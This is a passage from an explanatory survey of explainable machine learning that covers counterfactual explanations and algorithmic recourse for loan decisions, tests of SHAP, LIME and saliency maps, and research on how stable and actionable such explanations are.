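Their method works only for linear models, which add up weighted features as the bank in the example does, but it can prove when no permitted action would change the decision. The kind of search Wachter and colleagues use can't prove this, because a failed search may have missed a solution.

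Ustun and colleagues used this guarantee to audit whole models. In data on 30,000 credit card customers, they varied a routine setting that makes a model use fewer features. Accuracy barely changed, but at high settings some people had no recourse. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, since nobody can undo a past default. They suggest replacing it with a feature that records only recent defaults.

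Using a second dataset, they trained one model on everyone and another only on people aged 35 or older. To be approved, the median young adult refused by the first model had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles, compared with 66 for the second model. Only the lender can remove such a barrier, though an explanation method can reveal it.

Limits that apply to everyone may miss those specific to one person, such as a carer who cannot work longer hours. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people beforehand which features they cannot change and how hard the others would be to change. In its computer experiments, firm personal limits substantially reduced how often the recommendations worked and how realistic they were. Softer preferences reduced both less, but the program could still recommend changing the feature a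 person least wanted to change.

### Changes that cause other changes

The methods so far treat each of a person's features as if it could change without affecting the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) illustrate the problem in *Algorithmic Recourse* with a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. An ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

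But suppose people in this example save 30% of their salary. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. 30% of her salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of her balance comes from something else.
2. Set her salary to the proposed figure, here $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

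Her total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Side effects can also cancel a benefit. If a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude for a rice paddy and the farmer moves it uphill, the temperature also drops, so the predicted yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, taking the actions' consequences into account, instead of the nearest altered case. They compared the two approaches on 50 people from German credit data whom a model had rated as poor risks. The actions from ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the ordinary method, but under the causal method he could wait one year and borrow $800 less.

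This reduction in effort depends on knowing how the features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues decided which features affect which, estimated the relationships by fitting straight lines to the data, and then used the resulting equations to judge both methods. If those equations are wrong, the advice that takes less effort may fail. Wachter and colleagues had left causal models out because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to lay people. They also had a different use in mind, helping people find errors in their data. If the bank has recorded the applicant's salary wrongly, correcting the record won't change her savings, so the simpler counterfactual is appropriate.

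Even a correct causal model doesn't show how hard an action is for a particular person or how long it takes. Beretta (2026) argues in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that effort is subjective and that recourse methods should account for the time before an action takes effect. For instance, savings from a higher salary build up over months. One tool in the thesis leaves the judgement to users, who change the features themselves and explore the results.

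### Ranges instead of single targets

Meeting an exact target may not be enough if the applicant's other circumstances change. If the applicant in the first example raises her income to $60,000 but her debts grow by $1,000 in the meantime, she scores 0.9 and the bank refuses her again.

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, compute a whole region in which every case gets the desired output. For this applicant, one such region is an income of at least $62,000 with debts of at most $21,000. To check it, the bank only has to test the worst corner, which scores exactly 1. The region gives her some room for error and some choice, but the minimum income is $2,000 higher than before. Finding the worst case inside a region is harder for decision trees, combinations of trees and neural networks, and Maragno and colleagues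 developed an iterative method for these models. Whether people understand ranges better than single targets is a separate question for experiments.

### More than two outcomes

When a bank can only approve or refuse a loan, the search has one possible target. Suppose instead that the bank offers a standard loan at a score of 1 and a more expensive loan at 0.5. For a refused applicant, a program that searches for any different outcome would return an income of $50,000, which gets her the more expensive loan. If her foil was the standard loan, the program has to use that as the target, and it then returns the correct figure of $60,000.

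The foil can also change which features the explanation cites, as in Miller's example of the bee, the fly and the spider. In Wachter and colleagues' formula, the foil can be entered as y′, which can be any output, but someone has to specify it. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, a tool with options for choosing which outcomes to compare. CFNOW first finds any change that produces a different outcome, and then improves on that change.

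### Text and images

Documents don't have features like income or debt that a program can adjust, so explaining how they are classified requires other features. In 2013 David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a web page "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the label. Their procedure could only delete words. CFNOW uses a more general version of the idea and converts text and images into features like those in a table. For example, a word can be a feature that is either present or absent.

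Images are harder because a classifier may respond to changes that people can't see. Computer scientists already had efficient methods for finding the smallest change to an image's pixels that alters its label. They use these changes, called adversarial perturbations, to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues point out that an adversarial perturbation is also a counterfactual. It is useless as an explanation because a person sees two nearly identical pictures with different labels. The altered image seems to lie just outside the range of real images, so plausibility matters at least as much as proximity. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals for images would need more research before anyone could rely on them.

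### How the methods compare in 2026

Ahmed and colleagues built Recourse Bench to run 27 methods under the same conditions, on four datasets and four types of model. Each test used up to 50 cases that had received an unfavourable prediction. They concluded that no method is best overall. The table gives some of their results for a neural network that uses 20 features to predict whether borrowers will default.

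| Method | What it looks for | Success rate | Features changed | Distance from the person | Distance from real cases | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | The nearest case | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| DiCE | Several different cases | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
| CoGS | A case with few changes | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 2 |
| CFVAE | A realistic case, using a second model | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 1 |
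| APAS | A case that stays valid if the model changes | 100% | 6.0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 4 |

CFVAE produced by far the most realistic counterfactuals on this measure, but they were also the furthest from the person and changed the most features. CoGS changed only one or two features and produced the least realistic counterfactuals of the five. APAS did at least as well as the 2017 method in every column, so newer methods have brought some improvement as well as new trade-offs. The averages seem to cover only successful cases, which makes methods that fail on harder cases look better than they are.

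Success rates depended heavily on the type of model. On the same data, the 2017 method succeeded 100% of the time with a linear model and 70% with the neural network. On data about reoffending, switching from the linear model to the neural network reduced CFVAE's success rate from 100% to 38%, and that of a method called LARR from 100% to zero. Good results on a simple model are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a complex one.

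In a separate test of diversity, Ahmed and colleagues asked for up to five counterfactuals per person. With a neural network, DiCE's counterfactuals were about four times as far apart as those of a rival method, DiverseDist, but nearly five times as far from the person's original data. They took 438 seconds to compute in total, compared with about one second for DiverseDist.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results published by the methods' inventors. Their figures came within 15% of the originals in 57 of 58 cases for APAS, 57 of 132 for DiverseDist, and 36 of 72 for ROAR, another method designed to withstand changes to the model. They didn't rerun the law school example from 2017, but confirmed on a small artificial case that the method behind it works as described.

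Most of the comparisons used the settings chosen by each method's inventors and a single random sample, so tuning could change the rankings. Recourse Bench doesn't yet include causal methods, text or images. Ahmed and colleagues describe its distances and feature counts as proxies for whether someone could act on the advice, and say that judging the advice's real usefulness often requires studies with people.

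## Tests of whether feature attributions and saliency maps are reliable

Anyone with access to a bank's model can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the altered application and looking at the output. A feature attribution, such as a statement that an applicant's income counted for −7 points, is harder to check because no single run of the model can prove it right or wrong. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They randomize the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes, compare several methods on the same decision, or plant a misleading cue in the training data and look for it in the explanations.

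These tests can show whether an explanation matches the model, but not whether it helps anyone. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman points out in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that a guarantee of faithfulness may or may not help people use an explanation.

### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

LIME explains a single case by fitting a simple model around it. For a refused loan applicant, it creates many variations of her file, runs them through the bank's model and records the outputs. It then looks for the weighted sum of features that best reproduces those outputs, counting variations close to her real file more heavily. The weights in that sum are the scores, which can mislead if the bank's model behaves in a way that no weighted sum can imitate.

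SHAP adapts a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. It starts from the model's average output, when nothing is known about the applicant, and adds her features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it joins. Since that change can depend on which features are already there, SHAP averages it over every possible order:

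score of feature j = sum over all sets S of other features of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of features and |S| is the number in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from other people's records. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so SHAP programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

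SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for a person and its average output, a property called completeness. In the loan example from the start, the scores of −7 for income, −6 for debts and +2 for the job add up to −11, the difference between the applicant's 74% and the average of 85%.

The usual explanation for images is a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and researchers have developed many alternatives.

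| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative values while working backwards through the network |
| Grad-CAM | Uses the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map |
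| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | Passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed |

These methods can give different results even for a tiny model. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (approval) for anyone who has a steady job or a guarantor, and 0 (refusal) for everyone else. An applicant has both, and SHAP compares her with someone who has neither.

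| Order of adding features | Credit to the job | Credit to the guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor, then job | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each feature scores 0.5, yet she could lose either her job or her guarantor and still get the loan. A method that changed one feature at a time would give both a score of zero. She might then conclude that neither matters, although the bank would refuse her if she lost both. LIME gives each feature 0.5 if it weights all four combinations of job and guarantor equally. The scores shrink towards zero as it gives less weight to the combination furthest from her own, in which she has neither.

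All of these numbers are calculated correctly. SHAP divides the credit for the applicant's approval among her features, while changing one feature at a time measures what she would lose without that feature. She would be mistaken only if she treated a feature's share of the credit as a prediction of what would happen if that feature changed.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two checks to test whether saliency maps do change. In the parameter check, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the label check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised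 more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so a faithful saliency map for it should differ from one for a network trained on the correct labels.

The checks covered a large photo classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. In the parameter check, maps from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, barely changed even after every layer was randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomization, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

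Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A map that neatly traces the bird may therefore persuade a viewer even if it contains no information about the classifier.

Later critics accepted the principle but disputed the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. Even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, so faithful maps of the trained and untrained networks could look alike. They designed tasks in which a trained network must respond to one particular part of the image. In one task, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted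 the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that even random noise does very well on the parameter check, because two random maps don't resemble each other. They also ran an occlusion test, which blurs the regions a map ranks as most important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, despite doing worse on the parameter check.

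Part of the explanation is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. The check may therefore underrate some methods and pass others that produce noise. Researchers still use it for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, treats the large change in its maps after scrambling as a sign that they highlight what the model uses. Given Binder and colleagues' result, that evidence is weak unless a test such as occlusion supports it.

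### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They didn't mind if the exact scores differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy made the refusal more likely according to one and less likely according to the other.

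Krishna and colleagues then measured how much LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods disagree. On a reoffending dataset with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On sentences from news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words.

For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored large patches or individual pixels. The correlation was 0.90 between the rankings from LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, and 0.001 between those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

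Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 academics and industry practitioners to find out how people choose between explanations that conflict. When participants saw a conflict, they chose SHAP 67% of the time and a method called Gradient × Input 7%. In about a third of cases they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published, and in another third they said the explanation matched their intuition.

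Fourteen participants had met such conflicts at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two measured faithfulness. The 86% that the paper reports as lacking a principled approach are therefore 12 people. Still, choosing between explanations by intuition is a poor way to find a model's faults, because if the model uses a feature it shouldn't, the faithful explanation is likely to be the one that looks wrong.

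Explanation methods calculate different things, so disagreement between them doesn't show which method is at fault, or that any of them is. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

Even a single method can give conflicting answers if the bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information. Depending on the random seed, training may produce a model that relies mostly on income or an equally accurate one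 that relies mostly on the ratio. A ranking that reflects each model has to change between them, while a fixed ranking is wrong about one of them unless it ranks the two features as tied.

They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP scores, which reduces flips to below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support, but it is less suitable for an applicant refused by a single model, because the average may not describe that model. European law entitles her to an account of the procedure the company "actually applied".

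### What SHAP scores leave open

People often take a feature's attribution to show what would happen if that feature changed. In one analysis of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use this case to show why such inferences matter, and prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these inferences are unsafe in general.

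Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and it gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying when the average is 60%. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the difference, so income must score +10 points. It gets that score whether the model's output would rise, fall or stay the same if she earned another $1,000. The score compares her with the average person, so she can't use it to work out how a small change in her income would affect the prediction.

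The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. For any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, such as an output that rises with income and one that falls, and for any score, there is a model of each kind that produces exactly that score. This is possible because the model's behaviour elsewhere can be adjusted to give the required total. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell the two kinds apart. In the worst case, their chances of correctly recognising a rising model and a falling one add up to at most 100%, which is no better than guessing by coin toss.

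The theorem also requires the possible models to be flexible enough, as most neural networks are, to take any shape near the applicant and to bend at points further from her. The comparison data must also include cases beyond those most similar to hers. The result doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. Nor does it apply to the plain gradient when changes are small enough, because the gradient measures the local slope, which SHAP doesn't determine.

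Networks trained on real data could behave better than a worst-case theorem suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions showed which direction to move a feature to increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

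Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That guarantee assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed also rises very quickly with the number of features, which is a serious obstacle for images.

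### Planting a misleading cue

Developers want explanations to expose shortcuts, such as one classifier's use of a copyright tag to recognise horses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits using explanations have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures in accurate models. But these successes don't show how many shortcuts the audits missed. To measure that, researchers plant a cue, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanations reveal it.

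Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one category. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that category, and as normal if each cue did so for less than 10% of images.

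The saliency maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps of networks that ignored the tag also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the two ranges largely overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for those that ignored it. The maps barely revealed the blurred background. They also gave no clear sign that a network relied on a cue when the inspected images didn't contain it, which is likely when a developer doesn't know what to look for. In an accompanying experiment with 200 people, SmoothGrad maps did not lead participants to reject the faulty models, even when participants knew about the possible cues.

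*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanation methods on the same task and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues.

The most direct recent test supports the sceptics, at least for common saliency maps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the misleading condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. In the balanced condition, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, and in the last condition, none did. Networks from the misleading condition relied on the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

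Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation, while what the network had learned about watermarks explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out even for networks trained on images without watermarks, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector. One of the methods was LRP, with the same settings that had exposed the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The horse classifier may still have used the tag, but the heatmap would probably have highlighted it either way.

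There are two reasons not to dismiss the maps entirely. First, the networks trained without watermarks scored 0.87 instead of 0.90 when half the test images had them, so the watermarks slightly affected their outputs. Some of the importance the maps gave to the watermarks may therefore reflect what the networks computed, even though they had never learned to use watermarks as a cue. Second, Clark and colleagues ignored whether importance scores were positive or negative, and the signs were what changed for Integrated Gradients in the earlier scrambling test.

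Newer methods do better on cues their inventors planted. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes adding a patch to a growing share of dog photographs. As the network came to rely on the patch, a larger share of the most important pixels fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a method that scores recognisable concepts. As networks relied more on a planted block of colour, their accuracy on clean images and the importance of real concepts fell together, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

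Another approach is to assess maps across a whole dataset rather than one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over the dataset, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. This could detect a difference too small to see in a single heatmap. It also reduces the work of inspection, since experts otherwise have to look through large sets of maps by hand (*RoentMod*, 2025).

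All these tests assume that the developer wants to find the shortcut, but developers can make explanations that hide a model's use of a protected attribute, such as race.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that if a post-hoc explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it can't tell which ones. Rudin also rejected the common assumption that a bank or court has to give up much accuracy to use an interpretable model, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as income and debts.

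Some accuracy figures from Krishna and colleagues' disagreement study fit her view. On German credit data, logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the features, classified 74% of test cases correctly, compared with 70% for a neural network, 69% for boosted trees and 75% for a random forest. On the reoffending data, all four scored between 82% and 84%. The credit test had only 200 cases, so differences of a few points mean little, but the complex models showed no clear advantage that would justify the difficulty of explaining them.

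Interpretable models solve only some of the problems in this section. Caraker and colleagues show that Lasso, a common way of building short weighted sums, can put all the weight on one of two correlated features. Retraining may move the weight to the other feature, which would change the bank's reason for refusing the same applicant, though each reason would be true of the model that refused her.

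Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that some of the failures come from misuse. Hullman says that people who rely on SHAP frequently misunderstand it, and SHAP does correctly calculate the quantity it defines. But professional researchers misread near-zero scores in the cancer trials, so warnings in the documentation may not be enough. Defenders can also point to flaws in the scrambling checks, but those flaws don't affect the impossibility theorems or the watermark experiments.

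Their best reply is that some models have no interpretable equivalent. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models "when feasible" but accept that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model. This argument is harder to make for a bank that scores applicants on twenty columns of data.

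## Tests of whether counterfactual explanations are stable and actionable

Entering an altered application into a bank's model can show only that a counterfactual explanation is true of that model at that time. The applicant may still misunderstand why the bank refused her, or spend a year making the changes it describes and find that the bank refuses her again.

### Many true answers to the same question

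The applicant in the earlier example, who earned $40,000 and owed $20,000, could have got her loan by earning $20,000 more, by owing $10,000 less, or by earning $10,000 more and owing $5,000 less. Wachter and colleagues recognised in 2017 that a decision can have several counterfactuals, and suggested that a varied set is often more informative than the closest one alone.

Different methods can return different counterfactuals, partly because they measure the size of a change differently. Even a single method can return several counterfactuals for the same person and model, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes. Computer tests can't easily show which counterfactual is best. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), researchers design each method to do well on particular measures,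 then generally show that it beats older methods on those measures.

Whoever issues a counterfactual explanation can choose among several true ones. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows several algorithms producing different explanations for the same applicant in an Australian credit dataset. The paper argues that having different explanations can be useful when both sides share a goal, but that a company with opposing interests has an incentive to pick the one that suits it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a lender has to decide which interest rate its counterfactual refers to, and could choose the most profitable one.

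A counterfactual can also leave out what counted most against the applicant. A program that looks for the easiest change will skip anything she can't change, such as her race, even if it weighed heavily in the decision. She may then believe the outcome was under her control. For American adverse-action notices, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing an applicant with the average applicant, or with people who only just passed, and naming the factors on which she fell furthest short. This gives her a better idea of why she was refused, but not of what to do next.

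Offering a loan applicant several counterfactuals leaves the lender less room to choose for her. But each one reveals more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt a technique that gives away their intellectual property.

### Targets that no real applicant resembles

Adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a model, are also counterfactuals, but Wachter and colleagues thought that choosing a suitable distance measure and requiring realistic cases would distinguish useful explanations from them. Browne and Swift (2020) disagree in *Semantics and explanation*. They note that other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, so limiting the number of changes doesn't turn an adversarial example into an explanation. Some adversarial images still fool models after being printed and photographed, so it is hard to dismiss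 them as impossible.

Browne and Swift argue that the altered features need to mean something to people. A loan applicant knows what income is, but knowing the brightness of one pixel doesn't help a viewer understand why a picture shows a cat. Counterfactuals are therefore better suited to tables of customer data than to images, though a model can still behave strangely when its features are meaningful.

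A model gives an output for every combination of features, including combinations that never appeared in its training data. A random forest, for example, may contain a small pocket of approvals surrounded by refusals, with no real approved customer inside it. A refused customer's counterfactual, the nearest approved point, may lie in that pocket. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if you can move gradually from it to a training case that the model classified correctly, without the model's decision changing on the way.

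Laugel and colleagues looked for unjustified counterfactuals by sampling many points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case with the opposite outcome. They then checked which of the points with that opposite outcome were connected to real data. Between 29% and 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and model. The share of such cases was highest for data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the counterfactuals around a case were unjustified.

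Next, they ran three existing methods on the cases most at risk, those where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On a small dataset about iris flowers, only 63% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods were justified. On housing and reoffending data, the figures were between 84% and 100%, so the methods usually avoided the pockets even in these high-risk cases. Some models, such as logistic regression, have no isolated pockets because a single straight boundary separates approval from refusal.

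### Different advice for similar people

Two applicants who are almost identical may receive very different targets. Methods such as DiCE and the one from 2017 start from the applicant's data and change it in small steps, each of which improves the result, until no small step helps. Two searches that start from nearly the same point can end far apart, like two walkers who set off downhill from either side of a ridge.

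Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest lender could use these explanations to hide bias. They trained models for which standard methods recommended changes of similar size to men and women, so an auditor would see equal treatment. But a small, fixed alteration to the men's data made the methods recommend much smaller changes to them. In one loan model, altering a man's age by half a year was enough. Across their experiments, the changes recommended to the favoured group became 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models were no less accurate.

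These results show that an audit based on counterfactuals can miss discrimination. A lender would have to build such a model deliberately, though, so the results don't show how often models built without that intent treat similar people differently. Slack and colleagues found that the search for counterfactuals was harder to manipulate when they added random noise to its starting point, let it change fewer features or used a simpler model. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) calls it unfair to give similar people advice that differs greatly in difficulty, and recommends plausible counterfactuals over the closest ones because plausible ones should vary less.

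Unequal advice can also come from the model itself rather than the search. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) found in mortgage data that rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men to gain approval, even when the model met standard fairness criteria such as equal approval rates. They then trained models with a penalty for this gap. One version treated features as independent and cut the gap by more than half, with modest changes in the predictions. Another accounted for causal links between features and cut the gap by over 90%, but its predictions worsened more and the lender's expected losses rose.

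### Features are not actions

To increase her income, a loan applicant has to change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these may affect other inputs to the model. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose its score is 0.05 × income in thousands of dollars + 0.1 × years in the current job, and it approves anyone who reaches 3. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in her job for four years scores 2.9. The lender tells her, truthfully, that it would have approved her with an income of $52,000.

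| What she does | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a new job at $52,000 | $52,000 | 0 | 2.6 | Refused |
| Stays six months and gets a $1,000 raise | $51,000 | 4.5 | 3.0 | Approved |
| Stays a year without a raise | $50,000 | 5 | 3.0 | Approved |

The applicant follows the advice in the most obvious way and ends up further from approval than before. The counterfactual was based on everything else staying the same, and it didn't mention that her time in the job mattered. A causal method could account for this if it included the action she planned to take.

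Barocas and colleagues identify several other assumptions. One is that a feature's spread in the training data, which many methods use to measure distance, shows how hard the feature is for the applicant to change. Another is that the loan is her only concern. Advice to stay in her job is poor if she needs to leave it for better health insurance. A higher income would improve her life in many ways, so it may be worth pursuing even if the lender's program rates it as the harder option.

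The advice also assumes that moving towards the target always helps. But a model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more. Someone who overshoots the target, or gets only partway there, could then be worse off than before.

Personalised recourse addresses some of these problems, but firm personal limits make it harder to find recommendations that work. Budde and colleagues also found that accounting for these limits can reveal differences between social groups in how much effort the recommendations take and how realistic they are. An audit that assumes everyone has the same options would miss these differences.

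Personalisation also reduces privacy. To give suitable advice, a lender might need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to study. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her life to give her more control over it. People tell lawyers such things, but lenders generally don't share a lawyer's duty to act in the client's interest.

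### Advice that expires

Suppose the first applicant raises her income from $40,000 to $60,000, as the bank advised, and her score rises from 0 to 1. If the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold from 1 to 1.2, it will refuse her again, because she would now need $64,000.

Banks also retrain their models, and a new model may be as accurate as the old one but treat individual applicants differently. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) compared methods that make the smallest change with methods that look for targets in regions with many real cases. Targets in those regions were more likely to remain valid under a different model, but they required larger changes.

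Advice can fail even if the bank never changes its model, for example if the applicant's debts grow while she works towards the higher salary. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated changes like this with a fixed model and features that drifted over time. With stronger drift, the advice worked less often by the time people used it, even when it came from methods designed to leave a safety margin.

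They also proved that no fixed margin is enough for every situation, because for any margin, some combination of trend and delay will use it up. Asking the bank for new advice doesn't solve the problem, since acting on that advice also takes time. Their method forecasts the range of situations the applicant might be in at a future date and looks for a change that would work in all of them. It held up better in their simulations, but it depends on a good forecast.

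Advice can also fail because applicants compete for limited places, as Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*. In their example, four people apply for two places, and the cut-off turns out to be a score of 0.51. The two who miss out receive advice on how to reach 0.51, and both reach it. They apply again alongside two newcomers, one of whom scores higher. There are still only two places, so one of the people who followed the advice misses out again.

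Robust recourse methods try to make advice last. ROAR, which Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues proposed in 2021, looks for a change that would still work if the model were altered slightly in the worst possible way. *ElliCE* (2026) describes a method with a mathematical guarantee that its advice holds across an approximation of the whole set of nearly equally accurate models. Such methods generally require larger changes. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, an applicant might have to raise her income by $1,000 when $100 would be enough today. Ceccon and colleagues find a similar trade-off in competitive settings, where higher targets make the advice more reliable for those who reach them, but fewer people do.

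The lender could bear this risk instead. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender must approve an applicant who makes the recommended changes even if its model has changed. This would protect the applicant without setting a harder target, but the lender might have to make loans that its current model rates as bad risks.

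### When following the advice makes it fail

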